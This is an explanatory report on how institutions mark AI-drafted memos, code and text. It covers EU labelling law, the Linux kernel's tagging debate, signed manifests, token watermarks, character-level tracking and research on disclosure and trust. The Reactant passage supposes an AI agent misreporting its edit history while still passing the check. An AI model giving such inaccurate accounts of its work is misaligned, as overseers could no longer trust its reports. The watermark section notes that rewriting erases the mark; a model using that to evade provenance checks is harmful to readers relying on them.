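# Marking AI-written content inside institutions, and what the marks do for oversight

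## What it means to mark AI-written work, and what the marks are for

Many offices now work from reports, memos, code and case files that an AI system drafted and a person approved. Marking such work means attaching a sign, visible to readers or readable by software, that lets someone tell later that an AI system produced some or all of it. For example, an analyst in a city's transport department asks a language model (software that writes text in reply to instructions) to draft three of the nine paragraphs in a budget memo: a summary of last year's spending, an explanation of an overspend on vehicle repairs, and a forecast that fuel costs will fall by 4% next year. The analyst corrects a figure in the summary, rewrites half of the explanation and leaves the forecast unchanged. A manager reads the memo and signs it. Two months later, a colleague in another office copies the sentence about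 fuel costs into a paper for the board.

The memo is a work product, meaning a document, piece of code or record that someone makes in the course of an institution's business. The manager is its reviewer, the person who must check it before anyone approves or relies on it. Some institutions give part of that job to a second AI system, which is then a reviewer too. The original AI draft is the text the model returned to the analyst. The board paper is a derived document because it borrows from the memo. Provenance is where a piece of content came from, who or what produced it, and what anyone has done to it since. The fuel sentence's provenance is that a model wrote it, nobody edited it, a manager signed the memo containing it, and a colleague copied it from the memo.

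An AI-origin mark is any sign, visible or machine-readable, that an AI system produced some or all of a work product. A disclosure label is a mark made of words that a reader sees, such as a line at the foot of each page.

Arrangements like this one are no longer unusual. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers who review documents in their field at least once a quarter, and 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as write text, on its organisational or workflow charts. In the researchers' example, which is close to the budget memo, an agent in a finance department reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, drafts a short approval memo that summarises any discrepancies, and recommends that the manager approve, reject or hold the payment. The manager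 has to sign before any money moves. In two 2025 surveys that Wiles and colleagues cite, Singla and colleagues found that 23% of organisations had adopted agents of this kind, and Ransbotham and colleagues found that 35% had, with another 44% planning to do so soon.

All of these figures count organisations that have the tools, so nobody can use them to work out what share of the memos on a given manager's desk began as AI drafts. The 1,261 managers also came from a commercial network of experts, so their 23% is a rough guide to businesses in general.

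### Alerting, allocating time, tracing

The department might want a mark on its memo for any of three reasons, and each makes different demands on the mark.

The most obvious purpose of a mark is to alert the manager. A language model can produce an invented figure as fluently as a correct one, so polished writing, which might suggest care in a colleague's draft, is weak evidence of it here. A manager who knows that a model produced the forecast has reason to ask for its source. For this to work, the manager has to see the mark before or while reading, understand it, and then read differently. The last step is the least certain. Even the mark's wording can matter. Wiles and colleagues found that calling the producer of a draft an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" changed how many errors some managers caught.

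Marks can also help a manager decide what to check when there isn't time to check everything. Suppose a stack of memos holds 100 paragraphs, AI drafted 30 of them, and the manager has time to verify 30 against their sources. Suppose also that 10% of the AI paragraphs and 5% of the human ones contain an error, and that verifying a paragraph always exposes it. On average, the stack then holds 6.5 errors. Checking 30 paragraphs at random finds about two of them, while checking the 30 marked paragraphs finds three but misses all 3.5 in the human text. These numbers are invented, but in general the marks help only if AI paragraphs contain errors more often than human ones. If both kinds are wrong equally often, the marks don't help the manager choose, and if human paragraphs are wrong more often, checking the marked ones finds fewer errors than checking at random. The marks also don't help if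 AI drafted all 100 paragraphs, because every paragraph is marked.

Tracing AI-written text may become necessary long after the text was produced. Suppose the department learns in November that the version of the model it used in spring misread negative numbers in spreadsheets. Someone must then find every text that version produced and every document that borrowed from one. A mark for tracing doesn't need to be visible to readers, but it must record the tool, version and date, stay with the text when people copy it, and be searchable by software.

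A mark that does one of these jobs well may not do another. A hidden field in the memo's file that names the model and version is excellent for tracing as long as the file survives, but the manager who signs the memo may never know the field is there. A banner reading "prepared with the help of AI" may alert the manager, but it cannot help anyone choose between twenty memos that all carry it, and it is lost when a colleague copies one sentence into a board paper. Coloured highlighting on the three AI-drafted paragraphs would show the manager where to spend the half-hour, but it would be lost when the analyst saved a clean copy for the file.

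The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary European Union rulebook whose section on labelling comes from a working group under Anja Bechmann. It includes a set of official icons, which followed user tests in several member states. People readily noticed all the designs, and those with a plain word such as "modified" were even more noticeable and clearer. These results are useful if the icons are meant to alert people. But noticing is only the first step, and the tests cannot show whether people who saw an icon went on to find more mistakes.

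The Code states that disclosure is meant to inform people of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A manager who reads an "AI" mark as "probably wrong", or as "probably fine, the software is good at this", is adding a judgement that the mark does not contain.

### What the mark covers and what it asserts

A label on the whole memo is accurate, but the manager can't tell from it which three of the nine paragraphs the model drafted. A passage-level mark shows this because it is attached to particular words, sentences or lines. The Code allows both. Its default for published text is a label at the top or near the headline, but "where appropriate" an organisation may label only the part that AI generated or altered. It also has separate icons for wholly AI-generated and partly AI-modified content.

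Institutions that mark individual passages, rather than whole documents, have to decide what counts as an AI passage once people have worked on it. The paragraph about the overspend, for example, is now half the analyst's work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address the reverse case, in which AI edits human writing. They treat grammar correction, light polishing and translation as standard editing that needs no mark, but require one for summaries and for paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. An AI summary of an analyst's own notes would therefore count as AI-generated, even if every fact in it came from the analyst. Any office that marks passages needs a comparable rule for human edits to AI text, though some paragraphs will be hard to classify under any rule.

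A second distinction is between "AI wrote this" and "a person has checked this". Both, either or neither can be true of a text, and neither is true of human writing that nobody checked. The fuel forecast will still have come from a language model however many people later verify it. A record of checking applies only to the version that was read and the person who read it, and it lapses when someone changes the words. The manager's signature on the memo records approval, whether or not the manager looked up the price of diesel.

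If an office removes the marks showing which parts of a memo an AI wrote once a manager has signed it, readers can still see that someone is responsible for the memo. But if a fault in the AI is discovered later, nobody can find the paragraphs it may have affected.

### Why public labelling duties mostly miss internal documents

European Union law makes a similar swap for published text, which is one reason institutions cannot simply copy it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties concern written work.

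One duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system professionally. In the memo's case, the deployer is the city, and the analyst has no separate duty. A deployer must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

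The budget memo does not need the exception, because it is unpublished and so falls outside the disclosure duty. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a text is published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can access it. The guidelines give an organisation's internal texts, including those on a corporate network, as examples of unpublished text. A consultant's compliance advice to a client also falls outside the duty. This exclusion applies only to text. Under the Code, a company should still disclose a deep fake that it uses only to train its own staff, though the notice may appear in the video's surroundings instead of on the video itself.

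The city may have to label its board paper if it posts the paper online. Public administration is on the Commission's list of matters of public interest, so a paper containing AI-generated text would need a label unless the exception applied. This holds even for text the model wrote before August 2026, if the city publishes it on or after 2 August 2026. Whether the manager's signature would satisfy the exception depends on how the manager reviewed the paper. The Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least fact-checking. Spell-checks, cursory approval and automated reviews do not count, so an institution that uses a second AI system as a reviewer would still need a person to review the paper to qualify for the exception. The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, so if a colleague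 had a model condense the approved paper, someone would need to review it again.

There is a decent case for exempting reviewed text from labelling. The public mostly needs somebody who answers for the words, and an editor who has checked the facts can do that for a machine's draft as well as for a reporter's. But outsiders cannot tell whether the checking happened. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* requires signatories other than media companies to have a review policy, name whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the staff and procedures behind the review, but it expressly exempts them from documenting the review of any individual text. An unlabelled page on a public website may be human writing, AI writing that an expert checked line by line, or AI writing that somebody forgot to label.

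The exception would work badly as a rule inside an institution. An alerting mark exists to help the manager review the text, so the prospect of that review is no reason to leave the mark off. People tracing a text also need to know its origin as much after sign-off as before.

The other duty falls on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and it covers output used only inside an office as well as output that is published. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on any text, images, audio or video their systems generate, and make that output detectable as artificial. Source code is exempt, and the exemption can include the comments programmers leave in it. The Commission also exempts some business applications, but only if the output is strictly technical, only a limited and predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will see it, and safeguards keep it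 from leaving the company. Systems open to the public cannot use that exemption, so a budget forecast from a general-purpose chatbot would not qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, and that date has passed. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page, and the Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the part for providers. Anthropic now attaches machine-readable marks to the text of its Claude models for users everywhere, according to The Next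 Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026).

The three paragraphs in the transport memo may well have carried a mark when they left the model. It would be of little use to the manager, who would have to suspect something and run a detection tool to find it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, states that deployers of deep fakes cannot rely on the provider's embedded mark as disclosure, because people must be able to perceive a disclosure without special tools. The mark is also of limited use for tracing. Providers need not keep a full history of the content, and the Commission's guidelines tell them not to process information about its creator for marking purposes. The department has to record for itself who on its staff asked for the forecast, who changed it and who approved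 it.

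## How marks are attached to text and code

The simplest record the transport department can keep is a sentence in the memo itself. The analyst types "AI was used in preparing this memo" at the foot of the page. The word processor stores the line like any other text, and everyone who opens or prints the memo can read it. The method fails if the analyst forgets to add the line or a colleague later deletes it.

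Even a statement that stays in place may convey very little. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, calls such statements "often true but weak", because a reader cannot learn from them whether the model shaped the argument or fixed the spelling, or whether anyone checked the result. Xexéo cites more demanding guidance from the robotics society of IEEE, an association of engineers, which asks authors to name the AI system, identify the sections that contain its text and briefly explain the level of use. Under that rule, the analyst would write that a named model drafted paragraphs 2, 5 and 8. The manager could use that, but the numbers would become wrong if someone inserted a new paragraph 3 without updating the statement.

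A metadata field is a slot in a file for information about it, such as who wrote it or when it was last changed. The department could add fields for the AI tool, the model version and the date of drafting. Software can search thousands of memos for a field in seconds, which is much harder with footers that staff have worded in twenty different ways. But readers rarely see the field, and it normally describes the whole file. If staff have to fill it in by hand, some will leave it blank.

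### Notes attached to code changes

Programmers who use a version control system such as Git save their work in commits, which are sets of changes stored with the author's name, the date and a message explaining the change. The message is an obvious place for an AI-origin mark, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried putting one there.

Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed written guidance for AI tools after the Linux kernel's maintainers, who review and accept changes, reached a consensus at their 2025 summit. In the documentation for Linux 7.0, *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. It also barred AI tools from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code and takes responsibility for it. Origin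 and responsibility were therefore recorded on separate lines, and anyone with a copy of the kernel's history could search for either.

In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the Assisted-by requirement because, he said, not everyone followed it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody was clear why the project wanted the information (quoted in Pinchart, 2026, a reply on the kernel mailing list). Others thought the tag was too blunt. In a message that Brauner (2026) answered on the same list, a colleague pointed out that one tag could cover a translated commit message, a few generated test cases, or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner thought each part of the kernel should decide for itself whether to ask for the tag.

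Brauner also wrote a compromise that replaced the model's name and version with "LLM", for large language model, and Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated it for comment. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags before applying patches (proposed changes sent by email). Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that it was easy to teach an AI agent to add how it had been used, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". The short form went into the Linux kernel documentation without Ryabitsev's addition. This may have dealt with the advertising, but nobody can use a tag reading "LLM" to trace the output of one faulty model version.

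The short form lasted only until October, when the kernel dropped the tag requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement and others left the tag out on purpose, so maintainers could conclude nothing from a missing tag. The current kernel documentation has no attribution section, though it still forbids AI tools from signing off on code.

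Some maintainers did want AI use disclosed. In the July discussion, one developer said that disclosure helped decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it, but that this didn't require a permanent tag as long as the information arrived in readable form with the patch. A similar suggestion in the October discussion was to put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers would then see the information when they need it, and it need not enter the code's permanent history. LPAR, a critical blog, objects that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to find out whether AI-generated code introduced them. The objection is fair, though a tag on a tenth of commits would not support a thorough search either.

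Much of the kernel's trouble came from asking people to type the mark. Newer formats have the coding tool write it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company behind an AI code editor, defines a common format for recording which model contributed to a piece of code and in which conversation. Git's "git blame" command lists the last commit to change each line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, it does not show whether a person, an AI or both made the change. One implementation of the format, documented on docs.rs, stores the file, line range, contributor, conversation, tool and version control details. A separate open-source program, agentdiff, connects to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex and writes a digitally signed record for each commit, with the agent, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the exact lines.

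Line numbers, however, change as a file is edited. If an AI tool writes lines 40 to 52 and a programmer then adds a line at the top of the file, the AI's lines become 41 to 53. The record is correct only for the version it was made for, so anyone checking a line in a later version must find the commit that last changed it and then look up the record for that commit. If that commit was a program re-indenting the whole file, they must go back to the line's previous change. Tracking by line is also coarse when two writers share a line. If a programmer corrects a single character in a line of AI code, git blame attributes the whole line to the programmer.

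Commits can also be too far apart. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, interviewed eight developers who use AI assistants. One had tried to commit after every change the model made, but found it "annoying" and often forgot. Participants also struggled to tell AI-generated code from their own. The researchers built EvoGraph, a plug-in that automatically saves the state of the code together with the chat, so developers can trace a change back to the prompt behind it. The eight were divided on whether reviewers need this. One thought it would show which sections to look at more closely, while another did not care where code came from if it worked and looked good.

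### Signed manifests and statistical watermarks

A metadata field is easy to alter, and a reader cannot tell if someone has done so. C2PA, a technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, addresses this with a signed manifest. When the department exports its memo, the software writes a list of statements about the file, for example that a particular tool produced it on a particular date using generative AI. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes, and signs the list and the hash with a secret key. A reader's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the reader knows who signed the statements and that the content has not changed since.

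If a clerk corrects a date using software that does not support the standard, the hash no longer matches. The reader can then tell that something has changed, but not that it was only a date. A valid signature also does not make the statements true. If the analyst pasted the forecast in from a chatbot, the word processor may sign an accurate manifest that does not mention AI. Xexéo considers C2PA especially important for images and other media, and adds that verifying a text's origin does not explain what part AI played in writing it.

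A chatbot's reply is often plain text, with no file to hold a manifest, but a provider can still mark it through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. In one common kind of statistical watermark, software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into halves, usually called green and red, and then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The division changes at each step, so readers see ordinary prose.

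Someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. In unmarked text about half should be green. If *g* of *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds half. Suppose a page has 200 tokens and 130 are green. Then *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, and chance alone would produce so many green tokens less than once in 50,000 pages. Now take the single sentence about fuel costs, with 20 tokens, of which 13 are green. The proportion is the same 65%, but *z* is only 1.3, and roughly one unmarked sentence in eight would score as high.

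The watermark therefore works better on a page than on the single sentence that the colleague copied into the board paper. It is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a table of figures or a quotation from a statute. A simple watermark cannot record the analyst's name or the date. Nor can it show whether the model invented the fuel forecast or translated one that the analyst had written in another language. The pattern stays in copied text, but rewriting gradually removes it.

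### Following each character: the InkSync algorithm

An editing program can record where text came from as somebody writes it, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. Laban, Vig and colleagues built one called InkSync, described in *Beyond the Chat* (2023). A language model suggests changes inside the document, and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. Each suggestion records the original words, the replacement, the program component that proposed it, and whether it adds new information.

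InkSync tracks individual characters because a writer may accept an AI suggestion and later delete part of it or type something in the middle of it. Storing the accepted suggestions is therefore not enough to find the AI text in the finished document.

1. The program tags each character the writer types as the user's. When the writer accepts a suggestion, it tags every character that the suggestion inserts as the system's and links it to that suggestion.
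2. It saves the document periodically.
3. At each save, it aligns the previous version with the new one, character by character, and moves each system tag to the character's new position. Tags on deleted characters disappear.
4. When an auditor asks to see where the text came from, it merges neighbouring system characters into passages and links each passage to the suggestion that produced it.

The alignment in step 3 uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the old version and the first *j* characters of the new one. D(*i*, 0) is *i*, since all *i* characters have to go, and D(0, *j*) is *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

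- D(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, for deleting an old character
- D(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, for inserting a new one
- D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*, for pairing the two characters, where *c* is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ

A program fills in a grid of these values, then traces a path back from the last cell through the choices that gave the smallest values. Each pair of identical characters on the path gives an old character's new position.

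Suppose the analyst drafts the fuel forecast in InkSync and types "Fuel costs will fall." The model suggests adding " by 4% next year" before the full stop, the analyst accepts, and the program saves version 1. The 16 inserted characters, counting spaces, are at positions 21 to 36. The analyst then adds "probably" before "fall" and "about" before "4%", and the program saves version 2. Bold type shows the characters with a system tag.

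| Version | Text | Positions of system characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel costs will fall **by 4% next year**. | 21–36 |
| 2 | Fuel costs will probably fall **by** about **4% next year**. | 30–33 and 40–51 |

The distance between the versions is 15, with nine insertions for "probably" and its space and six for "about" and its space. The first edit moves all the AI characters nine places to the right. The second splits them and moves those after the split six more places. All 16 tags survive, and the auditor sees two passages linked to one suggestion. Only one of the spaces around "about" in version 2 came from the model, but the distance doesn't determine which, because either choice gives 15. The positions in the table assume that the program keeps the tag on the space before "about".

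A change from "4%" to "3%" is harder to handle. The typed digit counts as the user's, so an auditor sees a human "3" surrounded by AI words, even though the model introduced the idea of a percentage fall. Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. If the analyst cuts an AI sentence from the end of a long paragraph and pastes it at the top, the alignment will normally treat the move as a deletion and an insertion, and the sentence will lose its tags. Tags can also survive when they shouldn't. If the analyst deletes "next year" and retypes it before the next save, the tags remain because the two saved versions are identical.

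InkSync also cannot trace text that a model wrote outside the editor. Laban and colleagues surveyed 64 professional workers and found that 80% used chat-based models to edit documents. Most (86%) added the model's suggestions to their documents by hand, and 17% copied the whole new version. An editor that tags only its own suggestions would attribute all of that text to the person.

### Why the mark disappears when the writer accepts

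InkSync underlines a suggestion while the writer is considering it. Once the writer clicks "accept", the underline disappears and the new words look like all the others. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that works similarly. Its suggestions appear in light grey and turn black when the writer presses Tab to accept them.

In both programs, the visible mark is there to help the writer choose. Once the writer has chosen, the mark is no longer useful to them and gets in the way of the next suggestion. InkSync uses different colours and line styles for different kinds of suggestion, so a page that kept every old underline would soon be hard to read. The writer also eventually has to send the document to somebody, and few people want to send a cover letter with some of its text in grey.

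Zhang and colleagues also studied whether people still feel that a text is theirs. Their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with generic suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach". Feelings of ownership were between 0.85 and 1 point lower on a seven-point scale in the two AI-assisted tasks, though the three tasks also differed in ways other than the use of AI. The researchers recommend showing where text came from while the writer decides whether to accept it, so that the AI's influence is visible and the writer has the final say. Their study had no version in which accepted text stayed grey, so it cannot show whether turning it black protects ownership.

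For a manager, the worst time to lose the mark is when a writer accepts a suggestion, because that is when the model's words enter the work product. InkSync keeps its tags after the underlines have gone, so an office can have both a clean page and a record. A separate audit view, which Laban and colleagues also tested with auditors, highlights the surviving AI text in yellow where it adds new information and in grey where it does not. The auditor can label a passage verified, incorrect or uncertain, which changes its colour. The language model itself classifies whether its suggestions add new information, and when the researchers checked 200 of them by hand, they agreed with the model on 97.5%.

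### Linking words to requests

A character's tag shows who produced it but not what the writer wanted. If the analyst asks a model to shorten a paragraph and later asks it to add a forecast, both edits produce characters tagged as AI-written, but only the forecast calls for checking the price of diesel.

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) compares several programs that record more of this history. HaLLMark links writers' prompts to the text they adopted, and separates editorial help from generating new material. It is useful mainly to writers, who can look back at how they used the AI. DraftMarks is more useful to a manager, because it saves successive states of the editor and shows readers traces of revision and the origin of individual phrases. Grammarly Authorship labels text as typed, pasted or AI-assisted, and can replay the writing session. Its "pasted" label catches some text that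 InkSync would miss, but doesn't show whether a pasted paragraph is a chatbot's forecast or a clause from a contract. Text retyped from another window still counts as typed.

Xiao sees two weaknesses in many such tools. They work only inside particular editors, so people who prefer another program must switch. And when one prompt asks for several things at once, it is hard to tell afterwards which part of the prompt led to which change.

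In Xiao's own system, Reactant, the writer puts each request in the document, next to the text it concerns. The analyst might type a tag meaning "edit: shorten" beside the overspend paragraph, and could add markers to limit the change to certain words or to protect others. A general-purpose AI agent such as Claude Code then carries out the requests one at a time. For each request, Reactant saves the exact wording, the text before and after the change, and any available details of the model.

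The agent must also submit a list of what it added, what it deleted and which old words it turned into which new ones. Reactant checks that the quoted words are at the stated positions, and that the listed changes, together with the unchanged text, reproduce the new version exactly. If both checks pass, it stores the list. Someone can then trace a phrase back through several rewordings and see the request behind each.

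InkSync has to infer a history from two versions, and as the retyped "next year" showed, different histories can produce the same pair. Reactant instead gets the history from the agent, which might describe it wrongly. For example, the agent could report that it reworded the analyst's sentence when it had discarded it and written another. The list would still pass the check because the resulting words are the same. Xiao acknowledges this and uses "verified" to mean only that the list is consistent with the saved versions, not that the agent understood the request or that the new text is correct.

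Reactant works with many editors, but only on plain-text formats such as Markdown and LaTeX, so an office that uses Word would have to switch to a plain-text format. It also records any change made outside the system as manual, including text pasted from a chatbot. Three of Xiao's colleagues used it for four months, which shows that it can run in daily work but not whether a busy department would tolerate it.

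### Recording the wording, the production and the review separately

All these techniques need a vocabulary for what the AI did. The kernel developers had trouble when one tag covered both a translated message and a wholly generated patch. Xexéo proposes describing each piece of text by three separate facets. Form is what happened to the wording after a first version existed, Generation is how the text originated, and Evaluation is how it was reviewed.

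| Level | Form (F) | Generation (G) | Evaluation (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | A person wrote it all | No review |
| 1 | Spelling and punctuation | AI completed words or phrases | Automated checks only |
| 2 | Grammar | AI wrote it from a simple prompt | A person reviewed parts or aspects |
| 3 | Local improvements in style | AI wrote it from a detailed prompt | A person reviewed all of it |
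| 4 | Reordering or restructuring | AI wrote it over a conversation | Several stages or independent validation |
| 5 | – | AI wrote it in a planned multi-step process | – |

A writer can apply the codes to a whole document, a section or a single paragraph. One label is not enough for the budget memo, as three of its paragraphs show. Suppose the analyst had the model polish a paragraph on staff costs, in addition to the drafting already described.

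| Paragraph | What happened before the manager saw it | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs | The analyst wrote it, the model improved the style, and the analyst reread it all | F3, G0, E3 |
| Last year's spending | The model drafted it from detailed instructions, and the analyst checked it all and corrected a figure | F0, G3, E3 |
| Fuel forecast | The model wrote it from a one-line prompt and nobody checked it | F0, G2, E0 |

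If the department puts "AI-generated" on all three paragraphs, the label is wrong for staff costs and gives the manager no reason to start with the fuel forecast. If it labels only the last two, the checked summary and the unchecked forecast still look the same. With the codes, a manager who has time for one paragraph can pick the one marked E0.

The scheme has gaps. The Form levels do not record who changed the wording, so the overspend paragraph, half of which the analyst rewrote, could get the same three codes as a paragraph that a second model rewrote. Form also has no level for correcting a wrong figure, which was perhaps the most valuable thing the analyst did. E3 requires only that a person reviewed the whole passage, so a manager who read every word of the forecast but never looked up the price of diesel could reasonably enter it.

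Xexéo offers three optional facets for cases that need more detail. Intent is why the writer used AI, Control is who directed the work, and Traceability is whether anyone could reconstruct the process. Traceability runs from no record, through saved prompts and full logs, to evidence an outsider can verify, such as signed metadata. These facets would distinguish a model that corrected grammar from one that proposed the argument, even if a person later rewrote every sentence.

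The number of possible codes rises quickly, from 150 with the three core facets to 18,750 with all six. Xexéo warns that more decisions bring fatigue, inconsistency and false precision, so the extra facets are optional. The proposal is a position paper whose worked example is its own text, so there is no evidence yet on whether two people would give the same paragraph the same code. The article as a whole gets F4, G4 and E3 on the core facets, and this single code has the same weakness as one label on a whole memo.

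Software could assign some of the codes. An editor that logs prompts and accepted suggestions could work out a Generation level, and could often estimate Form by comparing versions. Evaluation is harder to automate because a proper review may not change the text. For example, a manager who phones a supplier about the price of diesel and finds the memo's forecast reasonable has done the review the department wants without editing the memo.

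## How disclosure affects trust, and why staff leave AI use undeclared

Most of these marks depend on people declaring that they used AI. Even editing software that logs its own suggestions relies on people to declare what they paste in from a chatbot. So the accuracy of the transport department's marks will depend partly on what the analyst expects to happen if they admit that a model wrote the fuel forecast.

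### What declaring costs the author

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on how people respond when someone discloses AI use. Trust in the discloser fell in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

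In the grading experiment, students who learned that a teaching assistant had done the grading trusted the teacher more than students who learned of AI use did, according to a blog summary of the research (Glessmer, 2025). The students were therefore objecting to more than a teacher handing work to somebody else.

Trust still fell when Schilke and Reimann softened the disclosure to say that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed what it produced. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, reports that trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. It fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

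In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their average trust in the director was 2.38, compared with 2.81 for the others. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the ratings gives Cohen's *d*, which researchers often use to compare studies with different scales. Here it was 0.46, which most would call a small to medium effect.

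Participants who saw the ChatGPT notice also rated the director's working practices as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think people first notice something unusual and then question the person's effort and sincerity. They measured these impressions without manipulating them, so this order is a plausible guess. A dismissal letter is also a harsh test. Someone who dislikes a machine-written sacking may not mind a machine-written fuel forecast, and a manager who has worked with the analyst for years knows more about them than participants knew about the stranger they were judging.

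One of the four trust questions asked whether participants would give the director a critical task even if they could not monitor him. A lower answer is bad for the director, but an institution might welcome it. The department wants its mark to make the manager less willing to accept the fuel forecast unchecked. But that extra caution is bad for the analyst, who decides whether to declare AI use.

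### Whether readers still believe the text

A manager who learns that an analyst used AI can think less of the analyst and still believe the forecast. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed participants human-written news, travel, health and joke content and told them it was created by a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. When participants thought AI was involved, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgements of the content did not change.

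Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels had a small effect on how readers judged content. They surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, so the results represent the whole population better than a survey of online volunteers would. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in six lowering their rating by one point. They were also less interested in the policy, but they supported it as much as other readers did and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

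Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that AI labels had no overall effect on persuasion. Their 1,601 American participants read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, and the researchers could rule out a loss of more than about two points. Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly either. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the result is not due to people missing or doubting it. Older participants were a partial exception, because messages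 labelled as AI-written persuaded them less than messages labelled as human-written.

The label's wording may explain some of the difference between the British and American results. "Expert AI model" is complimentary, while "ChatGPT" meant little to many British readers in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. Both studies tested members of the public who were reading about policies and had no document to approve. If the manager responds as these readers did, a label on the memo could lower the analyst's standing somewhat but barely reduce the manager's belief in the fuel forecast.

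However, trust ratings do not always predict behaviour. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one among 40 news readers. Trust fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked sources more often with either disclosure than with none. A short statement might therefore serve the analyst better than a full account of prompts and edits, though a study of 40 news readers is too small to base an office policy on.

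Authors can also lose trust by saying nothing about AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues with research abstracts. Readers speculated about who or what had written the text when there was no disclosure, and including one ended the speculation and increased trust. An analyst whose manager already suspects that a chatbot was used may have little to lose by disclosing it.

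### How managers and colleagues judge declared AI use

Disclosing AI use improved how people rated the work in at least one workplace. Yang, Allen and colleagues ran an experiment with 45 managers from a consulting firm (*GPT in the Loop*, 2024). Two master's students acting as junior analysts wrote research briefs for fictitious clients without AI, then revised them with ChatGPT. The managers rated both versions. Those in one classroom knew which version ChatGPT had helped with, and those in the other did not. The uninformed managers could not tell the two versions apart, while those who knew rated the content more favourably.

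The researchers, at the business school HEC Paris, call these results preliminary. The managers had signed up for a training session on generative AI in June 2023, so they were probably keener on it than most. Since everyone who knew about ChatGPT sat in the same room, any other difference between the rooms could be mistaken for an effect of disclosure.

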